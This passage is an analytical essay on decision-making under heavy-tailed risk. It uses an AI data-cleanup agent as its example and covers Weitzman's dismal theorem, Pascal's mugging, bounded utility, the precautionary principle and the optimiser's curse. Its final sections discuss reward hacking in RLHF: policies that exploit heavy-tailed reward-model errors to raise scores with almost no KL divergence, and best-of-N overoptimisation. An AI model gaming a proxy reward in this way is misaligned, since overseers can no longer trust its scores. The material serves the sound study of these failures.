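Millner concludes that only the objections to the utility function survive. Constant relative risk aversion with η above 1 makes zero consumption infinitely bad. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. Under this utility function, society should spend the money even if the chance of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000, though no real society would.

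Millner proposes a utility function that is finite at zero consumption and approaches constant relative risk aversion as its parameter ν approaches zero. In an example with a very heavy tail, the price of future consumption differed by a factor of about 100 million between ν = 0.001 and ν = 1, but changed little above 1. Any positive ν therefore removes the infinity, but the sensitivity that worried Weitzman remains unless there is a reason to choose a large ν.

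Millner also relies on a result by Chichilnisky that, with bounded utility, sufficiently improbable events can't change which of two options is better. How improbable they have to be depends on the bound. If ACT is ahead by 0.5 units before the agent considers some remote disaster, and that disaster would cause a loss of at most C units, the agent can safely ignore it only if its probability is below 0.5/C. If C is a billion, the agent can safely ignore only disasters rarer than 1 in 2 billion.

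Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011) are more optimistic in *Weitzman meets Nordhaus*. They consider constant relative risk aversion incompatible with heavy-tailed uncertainty about log consumption, and solve a simplified version of DICE with utility functions that are compatible with heavy tails. Their optimal policies are finite and change little under reasonable changes to the inputs. More uncertainty led to less spending on emission cuts and more investment in the economy, which is also a precaution because a richer society is better protected.

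Bounding each person's utility may not be enough when an agent acts for many people. Millner constructs a population in which everybody's utility is bounded, but the average is minus infinity at low levels of consumption because of a tiny share of extremely risk-averse people. The construction assumes that risk aversion has no upper limit across the population, so it is a warning about averaging utilities rather than a prediction.

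Weitzman later conceded much of this. *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013) calls the infinite result "absurd" and Millner's overall assessment fair, but keeps the theorem as a warning that analysts of possible catastrophes should not ignore the tail.

### Looking for the tail in data

Nordhaus looked for heavy tails in the falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimated tail index was 4.22 for falls of more than about 15% and 2.36 (standard error 0.75) for falls of more than 70%. Nordhaus concluded that the tail was not heavy enough for the theorem to apply.

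That conclusion is less certain for the worst disasters. If the inverse of consumption, 1/C, has a power-law tail, expected marginal utility is finite when the tail index exceeds η. With η = 2, the estimate of 2.36 exceeds the threshold by only half a standard error. Nordhaus's test also assumes a power law for 1/C, whereas the theorem produces one for ln C, which gives 1/C a much heavier tail. National accounts contain no examples of an economy losing 99.9% of its consumption, so they provide little evidence about the part of the tail that matters most.

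Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, tested whether the social cost of carbon, the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, has an infinite mean. They ran three climate-economy models 100,000 times each with randomly drawn inputs and estimated the tail index of the results. An index below 1 would imply an infinite mean and so support the theorem.

| Source of the estimates | Estimated tail index | Finite mean? |
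|---|---|---|
| DICE | About 6 or more | Yes |
| PAGE | Above 3 | Yes |
| FUND, future welfare discounted at 0.1% a year | 0.5 to 0.7 | No |
| FUND, future welfare discounted at 3% a year | Above 2 | Yes |
| 2,786 estimates from 148 papers | 1.1 to 1.2 | Unclear |

The figures are maximum likelihood estimates, and some other methods give lower values for FUND at the higher discount rate. The index for the published estimates was not significantly above 1. *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2022), the journal version, describes this in its abstract as "qualified support" for the theorem.

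These results are mainly evidence about models. PAGE draws its inputs from triangular distributions, whose hard upper and lower limits help keep its tail thin. Anthoff and Tol trace the difference between DICE and FUND to how each calculates damage. DICE removes a percentage of consumption, so some always remains, while FUND subtracts an amount that can approach everything people have. How a modeller represents damage can therefore determine whether the mean is finite.

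### Which premises hold for a learning system

Weitzman developed the theorem for climate economics. The 2009 paper lists "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes but doesn't analyse them, and none of the empirical tests involved losses caused by AI. The theorem applies to a learning system only if its premises hold for that system. Weitzman recommends judging case by case. We have strong prior knowledge about genetically modified crops (a high k), because evolution has already tried countless mutations. We also have good records of asteroid orbits and past collisions (a high n), but we have little prior knowledge or data of this kind for climate change.

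A newly deployed agent may have no disasters on record, but n counts every loss from the same distribution, including small ones. Two hundred minor incidents would make n large if disasters were larger losses from that distribution, but disasters are often a different kind of failure. An agent that deletes a temporary file has probably failed in a different way from one that wipes both a database and its backups. Updating the model or widening its permissions also changes the distribution, which makes old incidents less informative. Weitzman notes that the problem is worse when the underlying process changes over time.

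Counting disasters doesn't reveal their scale either. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* points out that a power-law loss has no typical size, so a forecast of whether a "disaster" will happen leaves out most of what a decision-maker needs to know. To show scale, incident logs for AI agents would have to record how much damage each failure did.

The infinite mean also requires ignorance about the scale of ln L. If L itself were normal with an unknown scale, its predictive distribution would be a Student-t with a tail index of n + k − 1, and with k = 1 two observations would be enough for a finite mean. Working with ln L makes sense when people are unsure of the order of magnitude, or when the loss is a product of several uncertain factors, such as the number of records destroyed, the number of customers who depend on each record, and the harm to each customer. The clean-up fits this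 description quite well, but an agent that might overspend on computing time at a known hourly price fits it poorly.

The third premise, that nobody can put a credible limit on the loss, is usually false for one company's own losses. If everything the company owns is worth 1 million units, it can lose no more than that, and with this cap the table of past losses gives a definite answer, which is HOLD after five losses and ACT after ten. Weitzman makes the same exception for risks that affect only a small part of a person's or a society's wealth. The premise is more plausible for an agent that can alter software running in thousands of hospitals, because the harm could extend far beyond the company that deployed it.

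A learning system's reward is usually bounded, since designers often clip it to a fixed range to keep training stable. The bound keeps the expected reward finite but doesn't limit the harm. If the software counts every loss above 1,000 units as 1,000, the agent values ACT at 0.9 or more and always runs the clean-up, no matter how much the records are worth.

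## From heavy tails to caution, premise by premise

When a loss has a heavy tail and nobody can put a credible limit on it, people often conclude that an agent should hold back. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Losses have a heavier tail than gains.
2. A cautious option exists, and its own cost has a thin tail.
3. Nobody can undo the severe loss, while waiting keeps choices open.
4. The agent should take the small probability of disaster at face value.

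The first three premises are easy to grant in the clean-up example, because a clean-up saves at most 1 unit, HOLD is worth exactly 0, and nobody can restore the records. John Rawls thought it reasonable to plan for the worst case under fairly similar conditions. The premises explain why a heavy tail favours HOLD, but whether HOLD is the better choice depends on the mean loss. With a Pareto distribution and a tail index of 1.5, for example, ACT was still worth 0.7.

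### Gains with heavy tails

The same reasoning applies with the signs reversed. Suppose a clean-up takes 1 unit of staff time and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a forgotten data set that the company can sell for G. ACT is worth G/10,000 − 1. If G has a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1,000 and a tail index of 1.1, its mean is 11,000 and ACT is worth 0.1. The agent should therefore run the clean-up every time, although 9,999 in 10,000 clean-ups find nothing. With a tail index of 1, the expected gain is infinite, and the agent should give up any finite amount of staff time for any chance of such a gain.

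A rule that makes an agent cautious about heavy-tailed losses also makes it reckless in pursuing heavy-tailed gains. Weitzman's theorem doesn't remove this symmetry, because not knowing a distribution's scale thickens both of its tails. Light-tailed gains are plausible for routine maintenance, where a clean-up can save no more than the cost of doing the job by hand. They are much less plausible for an agent that screens molecules for new drugs, since one success might be worth more than all the others combined.

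A heavier tail on losses than on gains isn't always enough, either. Suppose a clean-up saves 1 unit, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss with tail index 1.1, and has the same chance of a windfall with tail index 1.5, both with a minimum of 1,000. ACT is worth 1 − 1.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, so the agent should run the clean-up. Without the windfall, it should not.

The best-known story about heavy-tailed gains is Bostrom's (2009) *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon tries to talk Pascal into giving up his wallet. Ordinary promises of repayment fail, because Pascal sees perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would return with ten times the wallet's contents, and a much lower chance of 2,000 times, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much money. The mugger then claims magical powers. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has them and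 would keep any promise, however large. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is then 100 happy days, compared with the one he would lose, and he hands over the wallet.

Pascal resists the ordinary promises because his doubts grow with the size of the promise. If he always considers a promise ten times as large to be less than a tenth as likely to be kept, larger promises are worth less in expectation, and the mugger can't persuade him by promising more. This corresponds to a tail index above 1. Pascal in effect accepts a tail index of zero when he gives the same probability to every promise the magician might make.

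The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* relies on research into existential risk and humanity's long-term potential, not on claims of magic. The trick also works with threats. Someone who wanted to stop the clean-up agent could warn it that its next run will cause a loss of 10^30 units. An agent that gave the warning a 1 in 10^20 chance of being true, and put no cap on losses, would stop.

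### When holding back is dangerous

HOLD has been worth exactly 0 so far, but suppose the disk is nearly full. If the person takes a few days to get to the job, the system may crash and destroy the same records. Call the probability of this q. ACT is then better than HOLD by

1 − L × (1/10,000 − q).

If q is 3 in 10,000, the difference is 1 + 2L/10,000, so ACT is better whatever L is, and its advantage grows with L. In this case, a heavy tail is a reason to run the clean-up immediately.

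A much smaller risk from HOLD can also change the decision. With a mean loss of 11,000, the agent should choose HOLD if that option is perfectly safe. But if HOLD is only ten times as safe as ACT, with a q of 1 in 100,000, ACT is better by 0.01. The agent therefore needs some idea of what usually happens to jobs it defers before it defers to a person.

Sometimes the company can create a better cautious option. *The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) describes one way to avoid ruin, which is to change an action so that it can no longer cause ruin. If the agent can first copy the records to a place the clean-up can't affect, at a cost of 0.2, the clean-up is worth 0.8 with no chance of losing the records. That beats HOLD, and it beats running the clean-up unprotected whenever the mean loss is above 2,000. As long as the copy works, the company doesn't need to know how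 heavy the tail is.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that irreversibility can be a reason to wait even for a decision-maker with no aversion to risk. If more information is coming, an irreversible step gives up the chance to use it. Arrow and Fisher called the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value.

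For example, in a two-week version of the clean-up, L is equally likely to be 2,000 or 14,000, and next week the data owner will tell the agent which value is correct. The clean-up saves 1 unit if run now and 0.8 if run next week. The chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 in either week.

| Plan | Value if L is 2,000 | Value if L is 14,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it now | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
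| Run it next week, whatever the owner says | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Wait, then run it only if L is 2,000 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Never run it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that considers only two options, running the clean-up now or never running it, will run it now and get 0.2. Waiting for the answer is worth 0.3. Without the answer, waiting would be worth nothing, so the quasi-option value is also 0.3.

The example contains no heavy tail, so irreversibility can justify caution by itself. Waiting also makes the tail less important. If the higher value of L were 140,000 instead of 14,000, running the clean-up now would be worth −6.1, but waiting would still be worth 0.3, because the agent only has to find out whether L is above 8,000, the break-even loss next week, not how far above.

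The case for waiting depends on both parts of the premise. If the company could restore destroyed records for 1,000 units, running the clean-up now would be worth 0.9 and waiting only 0.7. If the data owner might not reply, waiting is better only when the chance of a reply is above two-thirds. Waiting also doesn't always preserve options, because delay can be irreversible too, for example if the disk will be full by next week.

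### Ten thousand clean-ups

A 1 in 10,000 risk seems small, but an automated agent may take it many times. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in n runs is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

This is about 1% for 100 runs, 10% for 1,000 runs and 63% for 10,000 runs. Taleb and colleagues use the same probability to argue that risks of ruin are unsustainable. Someone who survives one such risk has the same reason to take it again, and will eventually be ruined. They conclude that people should treat total ruin as inevitable whenever there is a genuine risk of it.

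For losses that a company can survive, this doesn't change the decision. Over 10,000 databases, the clean-ups save 10,000 units and destroy one set of records on average, so their expected total value is 10,000 − L. That is positive exactly when a single clean-up is worth running. If L is 3,000, the company's expected net gain is 7,000 units, even though it will probably lose at least one set of records.

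Ruin is different because it ends the sequence. If losing the records would put the company out of business, L has to include all the profits it would have made afterwards. The same formula applies, though L may be enormous. And ruin is inevitable only if the risk stays high. If engineers learned enough from each run to halve the risk of the next, the total chance of disaster would never exceed 2 in 10,000, however many times the agent ran the clean-up.

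The 63% figure also assumes that the runs fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the software has a bug that destroys the records in every run. The chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 runs is then only 1 in 10,000, but that disaster destroys all 10,000 databases. The expected number of lost databases is one in both cases. The shared bug is worse if losing all the databases at once is more than 10,000 times as bad as losing one, which is likely when customers could otherwise move to a system that still worked. Identical copies of one agent are more likely to share a bug than 10,000 different employees are to make the same mistake.

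### How small the probabilities are

A probability of 1 in 10,000 is not tiny, but the argument from heavy tails can depend on much smaller ones. With a tail index of 1.1, the agent should choose HOLD only because of possible losses above 10 trillion units, and a clean-up has a 1 in a quadrillion chance of causing one. In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal gives the same probability to the mugger having magical powers. Anyone who thinks Pascal should keep his wallet therefore needs to explain why the agent should still choose HOLD.

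One possible explanation is that very small estimates are often too low. Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a trillion, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 10,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in a million, and the break-even loss falls from a trillion units to a million. Taleb and colleagues similarly argue that people who distrust climate models should be more cautious about the climate, because distrusting the models means allowing for a wider range of outcomes. They add that this matters much more when tails are heavy. With thin tails, extra uncertainty might raise the chance of ruin from 10^−40 to 10^−30, which is still negligible.

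This reply supports using a larger probability, but it doesn't show that a correct tiny probability deserves its full weight. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why it is hard to decide whether it does. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of giving the holder anything.

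The series of trades looks terrible as a whole, even though each trade looks good. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has one of three awkward results. On a reckless theory, it is better to give up any sure gain for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. On a timid theory, it is sometimes permissible to refuse any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. On the remaining theories, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

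The same problem arises for losses. A negatively reckless agent would accept a large certain loss to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently larger one. Taken to its limit, the argument from heavy tails to caution requires this kind of agent.

There are good arguments for giving small probabilities their full weight. The essay *On expected utility, part 2* imagines 1,000 people drowning. A rescuer can either save one of them, chosen at random, or take a 1% chance of saving them all. The gamble will almost certainly save nobody, but it raises each person's chance of survival from 0.1% to 1%, so all 1,000 would want the rescuer to take it. The essay also argues from coin flips. Someone who is always indifferent between saving some number of people and a coin flip to save twice as many should, after seven flips, be indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 0.8% chance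 of saving 128.

The main alternatives lead to very different answers for the clean-up. In the table, the disaster and the windfall each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other stake is 1 unit.

| Rule | Largest loss the agent will risk to save 1 | Smallest windfall it will pay 1 to try for |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility without a bound | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected utility, capped at 5,000 either way | Any loss | None is large enough |
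| Ignore the most extreme 1 in 1,000 at each end | Any loss | None is large enough |
| Risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p² | About 5,000 | 100 million |

### Bounded utility

If no outcome can be worse than −B, a disaster with probability p counts for at most pB. A low bound has the same effect as clipping the reward, so the agent always runs the clean-up. If B is a billion, a 1 in 10,000 disaster can still count for up to 100,000 units, but the message's threat of 10^30 units counts for almost nothing. A high bound can therefore protect the agent from a mugger without making it careless about ordinary disasters.

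The difficulty is that the agent gives too little weight to further losses near the bound. Suppose B is 10,000 and losing one hospital's records counts as 6,000. Losing the records of 1,000 hospitals can't count as more than 10,000, so the agent would rather take a 50% chance of losing all of them than lose one hospital's for certain. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower bound for this sort of reason. An extra year of suffering doesn't seem less bad just because many others have already happened.

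They also object that a bound makes choices depend on events that nobody can affect. If enough good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world may already be close to its upper bound, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing. This objection is serious for an agent that aims at the good of the whole world but weaker for the clean-up agent, whose utility could cover only the consequences of its own work. The hospital example would still apply to the clean-up agent.

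### Ignoring small probabilities

The proposal to treat very small probabilities as zero goes back to Nicolas Bernoulli in 1714. In its simplest version, what the agent ignores depends on how finely it describes outcomes. Suppose the agent ignores any outcome less likely than 1 in a million. It will consider the outcome "the records are destroyed" if that has a probability of 1 in 10,000. But if its software instead lists 200 equally likely ways the records could be destroyed, each has a probability of 1 in 2 million, and the agent ignores all of them.

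Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, which sets aside a fixed share of the best and worst results and uses them only to break ties. The rule gives the same answer however the agent divides up the outcomes, but the answer can change if the agent applies it to a whole programme of runs instead of to each run. An agent that ignores the worst 1 in 1,000 results of each run will never take the disaster into account. If the same agent applied the rule once to 10,000 runs, it would have to consider a 63% chance of disaster. Applying the rule to the whole programme is better for a system that many companies use many times, but someone has to decide which runs belong to the same programme.

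Some people seem to do the opposite, giving tiny risks of death more weight than expected utility can explain. *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) discusses an experiment in which people imagined being offered $220,000 to swallow one of a billion identical pills, one of which was deadly. About half refused. Strong risk aversion could explain that, but some said they would refuse however many safe pills there were. Expected utility theory implies that these people should accept if the probability of death is small enough, provided that they value money at all and don't consider death infinitely bad.

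Blasco and Chichilnisky favour a rule that gives catastrophe a fixed extra weight however unlikely it is. In the clean-up example, a weight of 1 in 1,000 would lower the largest acceptable loss from 10,000 to about 909. Making the clean-up a million times safer would raise that limit only to about 1,000, so the company would have almost no reason to improve safety. People's answers to a hypothetical question about pills are weak support for such a rule, particularly since they may not have believed the stated odds.

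### Risk-weighted utility

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory keeps the utilities but changes how the probabilities enter the sum. The agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function that represents its attitude to risk. With r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p², the agent is averse to risk, and ACT is worth

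(1 − L) + 0.9999² × L,

or about 1 − L/5,000. The disaster counts about twice as much as before. On Buchak's view this doesn't count risk aversion twice, because utilities describe how good the outcomes are and r describes something else.

The rule treats gains very differently from losses. It gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a windfall a weight of 1 in 100 million, which is why the figures for losses and windfalls in the last row of the table differ so much. This partly answers the symmetry between caution and recklessness. Suppose a clean-up's possible losses and windfalls both have a tail index of 1. Ordinary expected utility is undefined, but squaring the probabilities makes the windfall's contribution finite and leaves the loss's infinite, so the agent chooses HOLD. Wilkinson, who argues that the value of humanity's future has an undefined expectation, notes that the need to compare such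 prospects at all may be a reason to adopt a risk-sensitive theory.

Risk weighting doesn't protect against Pascal's mugger, though. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a prize y with probability p is worth r(p) times the utility of y, so its value still grows without limit if utility does. With r(p) = p², Pascal's 1 in 10^16 becomes 1 in 10^32, but the mugger can make up for this by promising more happy days. For losses, this kind of risk aversion makes the problem slightly worse.

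### Accepting fanaticism

The remaining response is to accept that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes can outweigh anything else. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) illustrates this view with a choice between two donations of $2,000. One is certain to prevent a death from malaria. The other funds research with a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence in the far future. A fanatic prefers the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

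Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive but doubts that intuition is reliable here. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These results weaken the intuitive case both for ignoring small probabilities and for fearing them.

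Wilkinson's main argument is that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse, partly because they make choices depend on events those choices don't affect, even events in ancient Egypt. The debate is still open. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines this argument and a related one from Beckstead and Thomas. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a version of the Egyptology argument against Russell's objections. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of the arguments apply only to the less plausible moderate views, and that the more general difficulties apply to fanaticism too.

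Fanaticism also has problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories conflict with plausible principles about preferring options that are sure to turn out better, and rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every guaranteed finite one. Tarsney (2026) argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks but rules out the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and its opposite. If that is right, the designer of the clean-up agent has to choose how much weight to give losses with a probability of 1 in a quadrillion, because rationality alone doesn't determine the answer.

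### Ruin and the precautionary principle

Taleb and colleagues avoid some of these problems by limiting their argument to a small class of risks. Under their version of the precautionary principle, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to the whole public unless it is almost certainly safe, and its supporters carry the burden of proof. They apply the principle only where the harm has a heavy tail, can spread through a whole system and could end in irreversible ruin. For local harms they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

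They measure harm by adding up the destruction over the time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so the total is infinite, and any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. On this basis they would accept small amounts of nuclear power, whose risks are local and well studied, but severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants.

Gelman (2015), a statistician, is generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective but does not agree with everything in it. Taleb and colleagues report the worry that people will use the principle to block reasonable risks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected to strong precautionary principles in general because both action and inaction carry risks, so a strict principle forbids both. This objection is more serious when the possible harm is infinite. If restricting modified crops has any chance of contributing to an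 irreversible global famine, then restricting them and allowing them both have an expected value of minus infinity, and the argument no longer favours restriction.

The claim that ruin is an infinite loss is also doubtful. It holds only if the future would otherwise have contained infinite value. If the future is very long but finite, the loss is very large but finite, and the argument needs estimates of the probabilities. Taleb and colleagues do treat some risks as practically zero, because life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. This amounts to a probability threshold, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to count the variations if one of them had ended life.

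The clean-up is a local risk, so even Taleb and colleagues would leave it to cost-benefit analysis. An agent that could change the software in thousands of hospitals at once would be closer to their examples of systemic risk, because a bad change could reach every hospital before anyone noticed. The operator could reduce that risk by releasing each change to one hospital first and waiting long enough for faults to appear.

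## What optimisation does to errors in the specified value

So far, a wrong value for L has affected only one comparison, between ACT and HOLD. Many systems search through hundreds or thousands of options and take the one with the highest score. This favours options whose scores are too high, so even if the errors average zero across all the options, the chosen option's score will be too high on average.

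### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the agent can write its own clean-up scripts, each of which is really worth 0, the same as HOLD. It estimates each script's value with a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of three estimates is 0.85 on average, the highest of 100 is 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2. The script with the highest estimate is still worth 0, so the more scripts the agent writes, the more it overestimates that script's value on average.

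Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that it can cause substantial disappointment after a decision. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because errors are then less likely to determine which option is chosen. A correction to the article (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation figures but did not change this pattern.

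The curse can also change the decision. Suppose the scripts' true values are normally distributed with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, so nearly all of them are worse than HOLD. Of 100 scripts, the one with the highest estimate will have an estimate of about 1.5 on average, but a true value of about −0.2. An agent that trusts its estimates will run that script, although HOLD is better.

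As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In this example, true values and errors vary equally, so the agent should move every estimate halfway back towards −2. The winner's estimate falls from 1.5 to −0.2, and the agent chooses HOLD. The adjustment keeps the scripts in the same order but changes how they compare with an option whose value the agent knows.

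The agent can make this adjustment only if it knows how good scripts usually are. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to such prior assumptions when the same data are used both to select an option and to evaluate it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the aim is to choose the best option or to predict how well the chosen one will do.

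Many researchers do not correct for the winner's curse. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 *Management Science* papers on data-driven decisions. All but two evaluated their decision rules with a method susceptible to the curse.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers also search for high scores, by adjusting a base language model so that a reward model scores its answers higher. The score is a proxy reward, U, which equals the true value, V, plus an error, X. The worry is Goodhart's law, often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

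Developers usually try to limit the damage by penalising KL divergence from the base model. If an answer has probability Q under the base model and P under the new one, the divergence is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all possible answers. Training then maximises

E[U] − β × KL,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that the reward model's errors are small for answers that the base model would plausibly give.

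Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this protection can fail completely. If the base model's scores have a heavy upper tail and a finite mean, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. (A policy here is a set of probabilities for the possible answers.)

The proof constructs a new policy by moving a little probability to answers with extreme scores. Suppose that under the base model the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, a power law with a tail index of 3. One answer in a billion then scores above 1,000. The new policy gives such answers a total probability of 1 in 100 and makes all other answers slightly less likely. Since answers above 1,000 score 1,500 on average, the mean score rises by about 15. A higher threshold t gives the same rise if answers above it receive a total probability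 of 10/t. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above t is e^−t and the mean rises by 10.

| Threshold t | New chance of a score above t | KL divergence, power-law tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000004 | 10 |

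The divergence is roughly the new probability of the extreme answers times the logarithm of its ratio to the old probability. The new probability falls in proportion to 1/t as t grows. With a power-law tail, the logarithm grows slowly, so the product shrinks to zero. With an exponential tail, the logarithm is about t, so the product stays roughly constant. If the new policy gives the extreme answers a probability of t^−0.8 instead of 10/t, the mean score under the power law grows without limit, and the divergence still shrinks to zero.

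If the true value V has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence can change its mean only by a tiny amount, so almost all the improvement in the score is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

No penalty of this kind is strong enough if U has a heavy upper tail. The highest achievable value of E[U] − β × KL is β × ln E[exp(U/β)], where the expectation in the logarithm is taken under the base model. That expectation is the moment generating function of U at 1/β, and the heavy tail makes it infinite for every β. The price of future consumption in Weitzman's model is infinite for the same reason.

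Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are independent of the true value. The best policy then multiplies each answer's probability by a constant times exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because X is independent of V, the factor exp(X/β) doesn't change the distribution of V. If V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the mean of V under the best policy is 1/β, whatever the size of the error. Weakening the penalty therefore raises the mean true value without limit.

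The theorem about heavy tails shows only that bad policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely raise the score and the divergence together, which could still improve the true value. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. Once the average score is very high, a policy can raise it further by making its few extreme answers more extreme, but gains little from improving the rest.

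### When a higher score is a worse sign

The same contrast appears without a KL penalty if a system accepts any option with a high enough score. Suppose V is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table compares a normal error with a Student-t error that has a tail index of 3. Both errors have a variance of 3.

| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, Student-t error |
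|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

With a normal error, an option's expected quality is a quarter of its score. With the heavy-tailed error, a score of 3 is better evidence of quality than it is with the normal error, but a score of 100 is almost certainly due to error and provides almost no evidence of quality. An agent that made the right Bayesian adjustment would prefer an option scoring 3 to one scoring 10. With the heavy-tailed error, then, the adjustment changes the order of the options, even though all their errors come from the same distribution.

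El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. They found the weak form when the true value had an upper limit and the error was exponential, and the strong form when the error followed a power law with a thicker tail than that of the true value. Their rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is that selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the score and the true value over all options. This fraction is about half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

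*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines the terms by where the true value ends up. In the strong case, it approaches its minimum. In the weak case, it stays below some level short of its maximum. In the benign case, it still approaches its maximum, although the score becomes uninformative among the selected options. Under these definitions, the Student-t column shows the weak case, because the true value returns to its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call it strong, because the true value falls as the score rises beyond about 3.

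### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two small reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked approximately normally distributed, except for Starling's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous.

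Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also used an optimisation method to search for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best sequence it found was so improbable under the chat model that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13, while raising the average score by less than 0.03. That is a very small gain for so much divergence, whereas in the power-law example the average can rise with almost none.

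These results from 2024 are weak evidence about current reward models, which are larger and face stronger optimisation. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't guarantee one. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising against small reward models eventually made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models weren't independent of the true value.

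### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection, a simpler way to use a reward model, generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. It makes an answer at most N times as likely as before. With N = 64, an answer that had a probability of 1 in a billion stays below 1 in 15 million, so best-of-N can't raise the probability of rare answers as much as the proof requires. It still depends heavily on the top of the score distribution, because with 64 answers the winner comes from the top 1% about half the time.

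*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) simulated best-of-N with up to 512 answers, true values between fixed limits, and errors independent of the true value. It repeated each test at six levels of correlation between the score and the true value. With normal errors, more answers always helped. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, the results levelled off but never fell. With Student-t errors and a tail index between 2.5 and 6, the results rose and then fell at all six correlations, though a higher correlation made the fall later and smaller. With a tail index of 30, the results didn't fall, although the paper's theory predicts that they would at some much larger N.

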